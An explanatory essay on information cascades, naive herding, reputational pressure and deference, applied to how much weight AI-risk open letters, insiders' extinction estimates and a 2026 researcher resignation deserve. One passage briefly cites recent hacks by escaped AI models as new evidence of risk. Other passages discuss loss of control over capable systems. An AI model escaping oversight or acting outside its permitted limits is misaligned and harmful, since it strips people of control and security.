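|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 22% | 22% |
| 4 | 68% | 5% | 27% |
| 6 | 71% | 1% | 28% |
| 10 | 71% | under 0.1% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 71% | almost 0% | 29% |

The exact limits are 5/7 and 2/7. Someone who ignored everyone else would be right 67% of the time, so watching a thousand other people choose adds less than five percentage points. Most people's signals never became public. If the first 101 people had shown one another theirs, the majority signal would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

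In this model, an unbroken run of two or more endorsements has a Bayes factor of 2.5 for an outsider, regardless of its length. A reader who starts with a 5% probability that the claim is true should therefore end at about 12%, whereas ten independent endorsements would justify 98%.

The outcome also depends on the order in which the signals happen to arrive. If the first two favour the claim and the next two don't, everyone endorses it, whereas the same four signals in reverse order lead everyone to reject it.

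A group does worse when the first person to speak is slightly better informed than the rest. Suppose Ann's signal is right 68% of the time and everyone else's 67%. Bob no longer has a reason to toss a coin when his signal conflicts with Ann's, because hers outweighs his. The cascade therefore starts with him, and the whole group is right 68% of the time instead of 71%. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) call people like Ann fashion leaders in their survey of the field, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. They mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority, which kept the senior judges from swaying the others. Organisers of open letters usually do the opposite and put their most eminent names first.

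### Why a long cascade can break easily

Conformity that people enforce by punishing dissenters tends to get firmer as more people join, but a cascade doesn't, because the followers add no evidence. Everyone in the cascade knows it rests on a lead of two, so even a small piece of public news against the claim can make people use their own information again.

Suppose the news is exactly as reliable as one private signal. Its factor of 1/2 lowers the public odds from 2.5 to 1.25. The next person will now reject the claim if her own signal is against it, so her choice is informative again. If she endorses the claim, the old cascade resumes. If she and the person after her both reject it, a cascade starts in the opposite direction. A mistaken cascade has a 4/7 (57%) chance of reversing this way, and a correct one has a 1/7 (14%) chance. Both figures are the same whether the cascade includes ten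 people or ten million.

Occasional news therefore helps a great deal. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated in 1992 that if each signal is right 75% of the time and there are no public releases of information, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one release per thousand people raises that to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. People eventually settle on the right answer if the releases never stop, are independent, and point the right way on average.

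A possible real case of a cascade comes from a village in New Mexico where growers tried a new hybrid corn in the 1940s. It yielded three times as much as the old seed, and the share of growers using it rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3% because the villagers had decided that the new corn tasted worse. A fragile cascade could produce this pattern, but so could each family trying the corn and disliking it. A sudden reversal is therefore weak evidence of a cascade unless we know what people had privately learned.

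### What prevents cascades

The cascade starts because Carol says only yes or no, which hides her signal. It wouldn't have started if she had said how confident she was. Suppose Ann reports a 67% probability and Bob, whose signal agrees with hers, reports 80%. Carol would report 89% if her signal favoured the claim and 67% if it didn't. Dan could work out her signal from her number, and the evidence would keep accumulating.

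But a few extra options may not be enough. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes people who choose a number between 0 and 1 and whose loss grows as the square of their distance from the truth. If they can pick only 0 or 1 and their signals are right 70% of the time, the first person's choice reveals her signal. If the organisers add the option 1/2, she chooses it whatever her signal is, because it gives her a smaller expected loss. Everyone after her does the same, so nobody learns anything from earlier choices. Five options work much better than three, but if signals are right only 51% of the time, even 49 options are no improvement on three.

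Banerjee's model shows that cascades can happen even when people have unlimited options. The right answer is a single point on a line, and people earn a reward only if they choose it exactly. Some people have no signal, and the others have one that is either exactly right or worthless, but they don't know which. Someone who sees an earlier choice that might be exactly right therefore does better to copy it than to pick a point nearby. This case is less worrying for people forecasting a date or a probability, because they can usually get some credit for being close.

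Cascades also don't form if people share the evidence behind their choices. Even someone who goes along with the majority then reveals her own signal, and enough contrary signals will turn opinion around. But people have to share what they privately know. If Carol explained her endorsement by pointing out that Ann and Bob had endorsed the claim, Dan would learn nothing new.

Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that whether a group eventually learns the truth depends on how strong the strongest possible private signal is. In the example, no private signal has a Bayes factor above 2, so once the public odds pass 2 to 1, nobody's evidence can outweigh them. Signals are unbounded if, for any given odds, there is some chance, however small, of a signal strong enough to overturn them. With unbounded signals, if the crowd is wrong, someone will eventually go against it, and people who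 see her do so will realise that she must have had very strong evidence. The group then learns the truth.

That result offers limited reassurance, because learning can be so slow that an observer couldn't tell it from a permanent mistake, and nobody can check whether extremely strong signals are very rare or don't exist. The result also assumes that getting a private signal takes no effort. If it takes even a little, people eventually stop, and learning ends even when signals are unbounded. Reading a long technical report about AI risk takes at least a day, and someone who has seen a thousand colleagues endorse its conclusion may reasonably decide to skip it.

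The simplest protection is to have some people decide before they see what others chose. If eleven people with these signals vote separately, the majority is right 88% of the time, compared with 71% for any number of people who choose in sequence. Everyone who decides later can then use eleven signals instead of about two.

### Treating followers as independent witnesses

Dan worked out that Carol's endorsement added no evidence, but real people might not. In *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, Eyster and Rabin (2010) study people who assume that each earlier choice reflects only the chooser's private information. They find that such people can become fully confident in a wrong answer, even in settings where rational people never would.

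Suppose people now report probabilities, so that no cascade would form if they were rational. Ann's and Bob's signals favour the claim, and the next three people's signals are against it.

| Person | Signal | Report if everyone is rational | Report if everyone is naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | for | 67% | 67% |
| Bob | for | 80% | 80% |
| Carol | against | 67% | 80% |
| Dan | against | 50% | 94% |
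| Eve | against | 33% | 99.6% |

Bob's 80% already includes Ann's signal. Carol therefore counts Ann's signal twice, once from Ann's report and once from Bob's, and the extra weight cancels her own signal. Dan counts Ann's signal four times, once directly, once through Bob and twice through Carol. Eve ends up almost certain that the claim is true, even though three of the five signals are against it. A rational Dan would have ignored Ann's and Bob's numbers, since Carol's report already contained all the information in theirs.

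Finely graded reports therefore protect people only if they know that the reports overlap. Many of the participants in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, who failed to notice that several averages contained the same estimate, made essentially the mistake that Carol makes here. Naive herding is also different from an ordinary cascade in how it feels from inside. Someone in a rational cascade knows that the evidence is thin and will respond to modest news, while Eve would need an enormous amount of contrary evidence before she changed her mind. (One of Eyster and Rabin's proofs had a gap, which Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, repaired without changing the conclusion.)

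### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the first laboratory evidence of cascades in 1997. Their participants took turns guessing which of two urns was in use. Each privately saw one ball drawn from the urn, heard the earlier guesses, and earned money for a correct guess. When the early guesses favored one urn strongly enough that it was rational to follow them, most rounds produced a cascade, sometimes toward the wrong urn.

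Later experiments suggest that people follow others less than the theory predicts. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker 2010) combined 13 experiments and found that most participants stuck with their own signal even when they would have earned more by following others. The average participant abandoned her signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything above 1 to 1 should have been enough.

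The true bias is probably smaller than Weizsäcker estimated. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, reanalysed much the same data, about 30,000 decisions by almost 3,000 participants. They point out that Weizsäcker estimated the signals' accuracy from the draws that occurred, whereas the participants had been told the true accuracy. Even simulated players with no bias can look biased under his method.

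| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants followed others when it paid to | 44% of the time | 60% of the time |
| Chance that own signal is wrong before half abandon it | 68% | 61% |

With the true figures, participants followed their own signal 92% of the time when that was the better choice. They earned 87% of what they could have when they should have followed others, and 93% when they should have trusted themselves. Their stubbornness therefore reduced their earnings, but not by much.

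Following one's own signal may even help the people who come later. If everyone who would have tossed a coin followed their own signal instead, the chance of a correct cascade in the example would rise from 71% to 80%, because Bob's choice would always reveal what he knew. People who follow their own signals during a cascade can also break it. In *Self-correcting information cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran much longer sequences than earlier experimenters and found that cascades were short-lived. When a cascade reversed, it usually switched from the wrong answer to the right one.

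These results count against the idea that a crowd locks onto its first two opinions forever. They don't rule out naive herding, since someone can give too little weight to each person's opinion and still give too much to a crowd's. Suppose a participant treats every earlier endorsement as having a factor of only 1.2, when the first one deserves 2. She will be too slow to follow Ann. But if she thinks the endorsements are independent, twenty of them multiply to a factor of 38, far more than the 2.5 that the whole run justifies.

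It is also hard to know how far the laboratory results apply to experts. Participants in these games know exactly how accurate their signals are, and they know that the other players are no better informed. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites a field experiment at the Chicago Board of Trade in which financial professionals followed other people's mistaken choices against their own signals. An engineer who disagrees with a famous researcher about AI has even more reason to doubt herself, since she doesn't know how good her evidence is.

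### Several people and one chatbot

In the standard model, everyone has a separate signal. That assumption is becoming less reliable as people ask the same few AI systems their questions. Suppose some of the people in the queue ask one AI system whether the claim is true and all get the same answer, while the rest have independent signals. Nobody can see who consulted the AI, so a run of endorsements might reflect several separate judgments or one repeated answer.

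If the AI is less accurate than the independent signals, wrong cascades become more likely as more people use it. Its users have weaker evidence than everyone else, so they start following the crowd sooner, and their choices stop revealing what evidence they have. If the AI is accurate enough, one of its users will go against a run of earlier choices that conflicts with the AI's answer. That reveals the AI's answer to everyone, and the group ends up wrong exactly when the AI is. Between these extremes, a small improvement in the AI can make wrong cascades more common.

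Rational people who know about the shared source will also give less weight to a run of agreement and rely on their own signals for longer. This partly offsets the damage, but only if they know roughly how many of the others asked the AI, which readers of an open letter usually don't.

### How closely open letters fit the model

Open letters have some of the features that cascades need. Signing is a yes-or-no choice, others can see who has signed, and people sign at different times. Nearly everyone who signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter after its release could see that many well-known researchers had already signed, so they were in the same position as Carol or Dan.

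People who signed a letter before it came out couldn't see a public list of signers, although the organisers may have told them who else was signing. If they did decide separately, their names deserve more weight than the same number of later ones. A reader can find out which names were there on the first day, but rarely what the organisers told those people by email.

People in the model also see rejections, which an open letter doesn't show, so a rational reader should be slower to follow a petition than Carol was to follow Ann and Bob. A naive reader may follow faster because she sees only the signatures and doesn't consider that others may have declined.

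Another difference is that people in the model are rewarded for being right. Nobody pays AI researchers according to whether their signatures turn out to be correct, and they may sign out of loyalty, hope of influence or fear of standing out. Copying for those reasons would produce the same long list as a cascade, but the signers would respond differently to new evidence.

Many signers also reveal far more than a yes. Dawn Song named the evaluations that worried her, which is close to showing her signal. Others have given probabilities, which should be more informative than their signatures. But Geoffrey Hinton, Neel Nanda and Evan Hubinger have all put the risk at around 10% or somewhat more. A round number like that can be a safe answer that people with quite different evidence may all choose, like the option of 1/2 in the earlier example. Even if each figure is sincere, it probably already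 takes account of what the others think, so a reader who treats the three as separate measurements is making Carol's mistake.

AI researchers also receive a steady supply of public news, from new models and published tests to security incidents. If concern in 2023 rested on two or three early voices, this news could have overturned it many times since. That the concern has lasted is some reason to doubt that it is only a cascade left over from 2023. This reason is weaker than it would be for a question like the taste of corn, because little of the news bears directly on whether people could contain much more capable systems. It would take surveys and dated records to tell whether researchers changed their minds in response to the evidence or to their colleagues.

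In the model, concern is no more likely to cascade than indifference. Before 2023, a researcher who privately worried about AI risk could see that almost none of her colleagues had spoken up, and might reasonably have concluded that her worries were mistaken. Her silence would then have suggested to others that she saw no problem either. If many researchers were in that position, Hinton's public change of mind could have broken a long cascade of indifference, and the rapid growth in endorsements afterward would have come partly from people revealing evidence they already had. Those endorsements would be stronger evidence than later ones from people who signed because the list had become long.

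## Reputational pressure: when people say what is safe to say

People in an information cascade come to believe what the crowd seems to believe. But someone can also agree with the crowd in public while privately thinking it is wrong, because she might lose a promotion, a grant or friends if she disagreed. In a reputational cascade, one person after another expresses a view because of how others will judge them, so some may sign statements they don't believe.

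### Why it is safer to be wrong in company

Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) showed that managers who worry about their reputations may copy one another's investments and ignore what they privately know. The same reasoning applies to any advisers whom an audience judges on ability. In the model, some advisers are able and others are not, and nobody, including the advisers, knows which are which. Able advisers tend to receive the same signal because they pick up the same facts, while the others receive noise.

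Suppose half of all advisers are able. An able adviser's signal is right 80% of the time, and any two able advisers get the same signal. Everyone else's signal is a coin toss. Two advisers speak in turn, the truth comes out, and the audience works out how likely it is that the second adviser is able. If the audience assumes that both reported their own signals, it reaches these figures:

| | Second adviser agreed with the first | Second adviser disagreed |
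|---|---|---|
| She turns out to be right | 65% | 53% |
| She turns out to be wrong | 46% | 13% |

Whatever the truth is, an adviser looks better if she agreed with the other adviser. Being wrong alone is especially damaging, because two able advisers would never have disagreed. When both are wrong, the audience can attribute the mistake to bad luck that would have misled anyone.

Copying can protect an adviser's reputation even when the audience knows she is doing it. If everyone knows that the second adviser always copies, the audience learns nothing from her agreement and still gives her a 50% chance of being able. If she disagrees because her own signal points the other way, that estimate moves to 53% or 13% with equal probability. The average is 33%, so she does better to copy.

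Scharfstein and Stein thought this result depended on able advisers getting correlated signals. In a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the correlation is unnecessary, except in degenerate cases. An adviser who wants to turn out right has a reason to give whatever answer is more probable in light of what earlier speakers said, even if she would be blamed as much for being wrong with others as for being wrong alone.

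Advisers' predictions about extinction may not be proved right or wrong during anyone's career. The audience can then judge an adviser only by whether she agrees with others. In the example, the audience would put the chance that she is able at 60% if she agreed and 33% if she didn't.

Eminent people may find it easier to dissent. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* presents a model in which decision makers with a high reputation herd less, because they trust their own information more and a mistake hurts them less. Hinton, a prizewinner who was leaving Google, risked less by speaking about AI risk in 2023 than a doctoral student with the same evidence would have.

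### One threshold out of a hundred

The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when social pressure leads people to publicly state a view that differs from their private one. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that people weigh the discomfort of lying against what others will do to them if they are honest. Since one voice seldom changes the outcome, these two considerations usually decide what they say. Kuran used this to explain why the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who had privately opposed them.

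In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how abruptly public behaviour can change. Suppose 100 researchers all privately worry about AI risk. Each has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must speak before she will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one researcher at each number. The researcher with threshold 0 speaks first, which prompts the one with threshold 1, then the one with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

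If one researcher's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first researcher speaks and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak. An outsider who counts voices would think that 100% of the field was worried in the first case and 1% in the second, although the researchers' private opinions are the same in both.

The silence is also easy to break. If some news makes everyone slightly bolder, so that each threshold falls by one, all 100 researchers speak. Publicly stated concern rises from 1% to 100%, although private concern has barely changed.

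A perfect ladder of thresholds is contrived, and real groups would usually produce smaller jumps, but the example shows what an open letter can do that a lone speaker can't. Suppose an organiser privately promises the silent group that she will publish a letter only if at least 50 people sign. Fifty of the researchers are willing to speak if 49 others do, so they can all sign, and the other 50 then follow. When the Center for AI Safety introduced its 2023 extinction statement, it said that voicing concern about the most severe risks can be hard and that the statement was meant to overcome this obstacle. The Center published the statement with hundreds of names already attached, so no signer had to be the first to speak publicly.

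### How repetition and reputation combine

Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein combined the two kinds of cascade in a 1999 article on risk regulation. They started from the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an availability cascade, people hear a warning so often that it comes to mind easily, so the danger seems more likely and more people repeat the warning. Doubters notice that dissent makes them look callous or ignorant, and some keep quiet or join in. Newcomers then hear the warning more often and the doubts less often, so they find the warning more convincing.

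Reputational pressure can therefore change what people believe as well as what they say. If the doubters know something important but stay silent, everyone else misses it.

Kuran and Sunstein also describe "availability entrepreneurs", activists who understand this process and try to start it. One of their cases is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls beside a buried chemical dump, where residents' fears became national news in 1978. They argue that the alarm shaped American law on toxic waste even though the evidence of harm to residents was weak.

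*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one. We therefore have no reason to reject a warning just because it spread this way.

### Hidden concern and hidden doubt

Before 2023, the pressure on AI researchers was probably mostly to keep quiet about their concerns. Some of that pressure remained after the open letters appeared. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025), Bagiński and Buteau argued that many worried people at AI companies privately preferred a ban on artificial general intelligence to the current race, and urged them to say so.

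In the discussion that followed, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind recalled a vague fear of speaking publicly while at OpenAI, even when they hardly cared whether they stayed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind expected that large companies let employees talk to journalists only if they trust them to avoid damaging headlines. He advised listeners to assume that such employees are not fully speaking their minds. But an Anthropic employee who favoured a global moratorium regularly said so inside the company and reported few social consequences.

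Nanda also told his critics that people may stay quiet because they disagree, not because they are afraid. He declined to call for a ban because he thought it politically unrealistic and not obviously necessary.

Some workplaces may now put pressure on people who aren't worried. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers complete extinction too improbable to be worth discussing. He says his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic often describe people at those labs as having "a religious energy", and he thinks working there distorts anyone's picture of technical progress. He also sees little room left for people who take AI risks seriously but don't expect extinction.

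Lambert describes these companies from outside and cites no one who admits to having hidden their doubts. More people have testified first-hand to hiding concern than to hiding doubt, but this is weak evidence that hidden concern is more common, because people who are still hiding doubts won't testify to them. The pressure may also differ between companies. In the 2025 discussion, an OpenAI employee said openly that the odds of AI killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades were tiny, and that speeding up its development felt good.

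The direction of the pressure determines which statements are still informative. Suppose 40% of a company's staff would privately worry if the risk were serious, and 20% if it weren't. The table shows the Bayes factor in favour of serious risk for each way one employee might act.

| | Employee voices concern | Employee doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 2 | 0.75 |
| Nine in ten worried people keep quiet | 2 | 0.98 |
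| Half of the unworried people voice concern to fit in | 1.17 | 0.75 |

A statement that goes against the pressure is as strong evidence as it would be if everyone were honest. If the pressure is against voicing concern, an employee's silence is almost no evidence. If the pressure is to voice concern, doing so loses most of its value as evidence, and declining to join in is more informative. To judge how much weight to give a statement from a company's staff, a reader therefore has to know which way the pressure runs there.

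### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a mathematician, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reproduces most of what he wrote. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving AI and "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed they must build such AI first because nobody else would act responsibly.

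His most quoted claim was that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also said that senior staff tone down their fears for the press. He later told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time".

Coxon also said things that made his warning less dramatic. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure it was under, but not fake.

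Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon's claim about an hour and a half later and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Lichtenberg reports that Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

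People who had worked at other companies joined in. Zeteo quotes Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic and said the worry was common among her peers, and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June and said many researchers there shared it. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI didn't know how likely literal extinction was, but thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei, now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

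Zeteo's list of nine people who sounded the alarm includes Coxon and leaves out anyone who disagreed, though SiliconANGLE mentions that hundreds of industry observers responded. Several of the nine were also describing the same colleagues. If Coxon, Marks and Wang each say that people at Anthropic are worried, those are three reports about the same workforce, and none of the three counted how many colleagues felt otherwise. Lambert, who disagrees with Coxon about extinction, accepts that a substantial group at the laboratories shares Coxon's views, though perhaps not a majority.

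Coxon's warning reached a far larger audience than similar warnings had, though neither the size of the audience nor the reasons for it show whether he was right. His post had over 150 million views by 10 September, according to Forlini (2026). Lichtenberg compares it with two earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike's, when he left OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, when he left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about one million in two days. Lichtenberg thinks the timing made the difference, because the public had since turned against data centres. Lambert adds that Coxon had arranged for the Wall Street Journal to have the story first, and suspects that he also asked safety groups to spread it.

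The replies could have come about in several ways, and each makes a different prediction about what the same people believed in private.

| Explanation of the replies | Private concern before the summer of 2026 | Private concern in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff had been hiding their concern | high | high |
| New evidence changed their minds | lower | high |
| Staff voiced alarm to fit in with colleagues | low | low |
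| Staff exaggerated danger to promote their company | low | low |

The evidence best supports the view that these concerns were long-standing, and some were already public. An hour and a half is too short to work out the risk of extinction from scratch, and people in the field were already citing Hubinger in 2025 as someone who could say such things and keep his job. Marks had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) also cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher already gave extinction or something similarly bad a 5% chance.

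New evidence probably contributed too. Marks cites the recent hacks by escaped AI models. Axios journalists had been talking to dozens of people inside the companies for months, and *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that these sources sounded increasingly worried. The conversations were private, so pressure to look alarmed in public can't explain the growing worry, though pressure from colleagues still might.

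Coxon's claim that executives are calmer in public than in private has less support. Wang and Marks confirm that concern is widespread, but that doesn't show that particular executives misstate their own. Dated private messages, or anonymous answers from the same people who speak publicly, would settle whether they do.

### Does money reward alarm or silence?

Fortune (2026) notes that sceptics have long suspected AI companies of advertising the danger of their products to make them seem all-powerful. Axios mentions two versions of this charge, that alarm raises a company's valuation and that it invites regulation favouring established companies. The timing of Coxon's resignation made the suspicion natural, since Nolan reports that Anthropic was then preparing a stock market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion.

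Saying that a product is powerful may attract investors, but Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence seems unlikely to. A defender of the marketing theory could answer that Anthropic has always presented itself as the responsible company, and that frank admissions suit that image. The image may explain why the company tolerates such statements, but it doesn't show that the people making them are insincere.

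Commercial interests can also suppress concern. Marks says developers carry on despite the risk partly because of commercial incentives. An employee who owns shares could lose money if warnings led governments to restrict the company's products. Companies can limit who speaks to the press, as Nanda described. Nobody has measured whether people gain or lose more by expressing alarm, and the answer may differ between a chief executive, who can benefit from new regulation, and a junior researcher, who mostly risks annoying a manager.

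Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, and offered this as proof that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still holds equity in OpenAI, so the proof isn't complete, but he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. Thomas gave up nothing by writing this, so it is weaker evidence than Coxon's sacrifice.

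People may also say what earns them status. A dire forecast may win respect at a company where colleagues share it, but scorn in a university department where they don't. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport, a computer scientist who doubts that systems built on language models can become superintelligent, attributes such forecasts from AI companies to ideology rather than marketing. He suspects that people at these companies see themselves as prophets of a new age. If he is right, the employees mean what they say, but their agreement deserves less weight because it comes from a shared worldview.

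### How old is a newly spoken belief?

A belief that someone has hidden for years is still evidence when they reveal it. Suppose a reader gave serious AI risk a 5% probability and took an employee's silence as an honest sign that she wasn't worried. Using the figures above for honest staff, he would have lowered his estimate to 3.8%. If she then says she was worried all along, nothing about AI has changed, but he should undo that adjustment and count her concern instead, which more than doubles his estimate, to 9.5%.

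He shouldn't also treat her statement as a reaction to this year's events. If she formed her view in 2021 by reading *Superintelligence*, it isn't evidence of what the 2026 hacks revealed, even if the hacks made her willing to voice it. A hundred such statements in one week would be evidence of a hundred old beliefs, many perhaps formed from the same book. A reader who already assumed these people were worried would learn almost nothing from them.

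The same applies to doubt. If the mood changed and a hundred employees admitted that they had never believed the warnings, this would show that earlier lists had overstated concern, not that AI had just become safer.

Few people say when they formed their beliefs, but there are sometimes clues. Marks's July signature shows that he was concerned at least several weeks before Coxon's post. Christiano had worried about AI for years, so the new information in his statement is the word "now", which suggests that he has become more worried about the near future. Readers can't tell how much insiders learned from the summer's incidents without knowing what those insiders thought in the spring.

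## Deference and double counting among effective altruists and rationalists

Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers. Rationalists want to reason more accurately, and many of them found one another through LessWrong, a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. The two communities share many members, who often post the same essays on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Many of them worried about AI long before the open letters of 2023, and they are unusually willing to state their p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In one of the earliest known uses of the term, in 2010, the LessWrong commenter Tim Tyler suggested that an organisation that wants your money to save the world may not be the best one to consult about p(doom).

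These figures measure somewhat different things, although they look like repeated measurements of the same thing when quoted together. Some people count a disaster that leaves a few thousand survivors as doom and others don't, and some have the next ten years in mind while others mean the whole century. People's estimates also influence one another through deference, which means moving towards another person's opinion because that person holds it. Deference can make each person's estimate more accurate and still make a list of everyone's estimates misleading.

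### Three estimates, one of them counted three times

Suppose three equally able researchers study AI risk separately. A concludes that the risk is 20%, while B and C each conclude that it is 2%. These are their independent impressions, meaning what each would believe before adjusting for what others think. The average is 8%.

A publishes an estimate of 20%. B averages it with his own 2% and reports 11%. C then averages both published figures with her own 2% and also reports 11%. The three reports average 14%.

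A's impression received two-thirds of the total weight across the three reports, B's two-ninths and C's one-ninth, even though B and C followed a rule that seems fair, giving equal weight to their own impression and each report they had heard. A's impression makes up all of A's report and half of B's. It also makes up half of C's, a third directly and a sixth through B. Publishing in a different order would have changed who received which weight.

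| Impressions, in order of publication | Published reports | Average of the reports |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 2%, 2% | 20%, 11%, 11% | 14% |
| 2%, 20%, 2% | 2%, 11%, 5% | 6% |
| 2%, 2%, 20% | 2%, 2%, 8% | 4% |

Double counting can make a risk look larger or smaller, depending on the views of those who speak first. In these two communities, the best-known early writers on AI, Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, were worried, so double counting is more likely to have made the published figures too high than too low.

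In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described what happens if people keep averaging. In each round, every person replaces their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates they hear, including their own:

new estimate of i = Σ wᵢⱼ · (current estimate of j)

The weight wᵢⱼ is how much person i listens to person j, and each person's weights add up to 1. If everyone listens to everyone else, directly or through others, and at least one person keeps some weight on their own estimate, the group's estimates converge on a single number.

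Suppose A starts with an estimate of 20%, while B and C each start with 2%. A is well known and sure of himself, so he keeps 80% of the weight on his own estimate and gives 10% each to B and C, who each split their weight evenly between themselves and A. After one round the estimates are 16.4%, 11% and 11%. After two rounds they are 15.3%, 13.7% and 13.7%, and they settle at 14.9%. A's original estimate has five-sevenths of the weight in that final figure. Anyone who interviewed the three separately would hear the same figure three times and might take this for strong confirmation, although nobody has learned anything new about AI since the first round.

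DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, attribute sensible people's repeated averaging to persuasion bias, the failure to account for possible repetition in what one hears. The first round of averaging can be reasonable, but in later rounds B mistakenly treats A's and C's revised estimates as fresh information, much as the naive herders in the cascade example counted Ann's signal several times. Experiments with small groups have also found that people fail to correct for repetition, though their results differ on which members gain influence as a result.

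In this model, people's influence depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are, so a mediocre forecaster whom everybody reads can outweigh a good one whom few people know. DeMarzo and colleagues also show that opinions on many separate issues end up along a single spectrum, like left and right in politics. If this happens among people who discuss AI, someone's view of how soon powerful AI will arrive would predict their view of how hard it will be to control. An outsider might think that two separate lines of reasoning led to the same worry, when both opinions spread through the same network.

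### Who says they defer to whom

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that people were already double counting AI timelines, which are forecasts of when very powerful AI will arrive. Many people could state a forecast, but few had done the work to form their own. Clarke feared that they were treating one another's forecasts as independent when all of them came from perhaps ten people. They would then overestimate their evidence, which would make them too confident and too slow to change their minds. Clarke suspected a similar problem with p(doom).

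In the comments, Evan Gaensbauer recalls that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI would soon reach a certain milestone. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted had told them. He spoke to a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people and ultimately from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The milestone arrived about a year later, so they were right to believe Hassabis, but their agreement gave Gaensbauer only one independent forecast.

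Clarke's post also advertised a survey, in which 91 users of the two forums reported in October 2022 whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long forecasting report for Open Philanthropy. Each of these answers came up at least twice as often as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, who was then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, came next. The organisers grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments, so deferring to all three gives less variety than deferring to three people whose reasoning differs.

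So many people named themselves that it is some evidence against Clarke's suspicion. But having your own view carries prestige in these communities, so respondents may have overstated how much they relied on themselves. They may also not have known how much they relied on others. One LessWrong user admitted that even when she thought she had her own view, it was heavily influenced by Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates, which had "trickled down" to her.

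The survey was small, anyone could answer it, and it took place the month before ChatGPT came out. Many people have since used far more capable systems and formed opinions from them, so the results are a poor guide to how much members defer in 2026. But the results show that, before public concern grew sharply, a handful of people strongly influenced what the rest believed.

### The argument over Yudkowsky's track record

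Newcomers to these communities soon encounter Yudkowsky, who has probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel 2022) argued that people shouldn't give his estimates more weight than those of other smart people who had spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel worried that some members were more frightened than they needed to be because they deferred to Yudkowsky, either directly or through others who had deferred to him ("deference cascades").

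He supported this with Yudkowsky's forecasts that had gone wrong. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology that could destroy the planet to arrive by 2010. In 2001 he thought his own small team would probably build an AI more capable than humans around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers having a deep insight and building such a system with little computing power. Progress since then has required enormous amounts of computing power.

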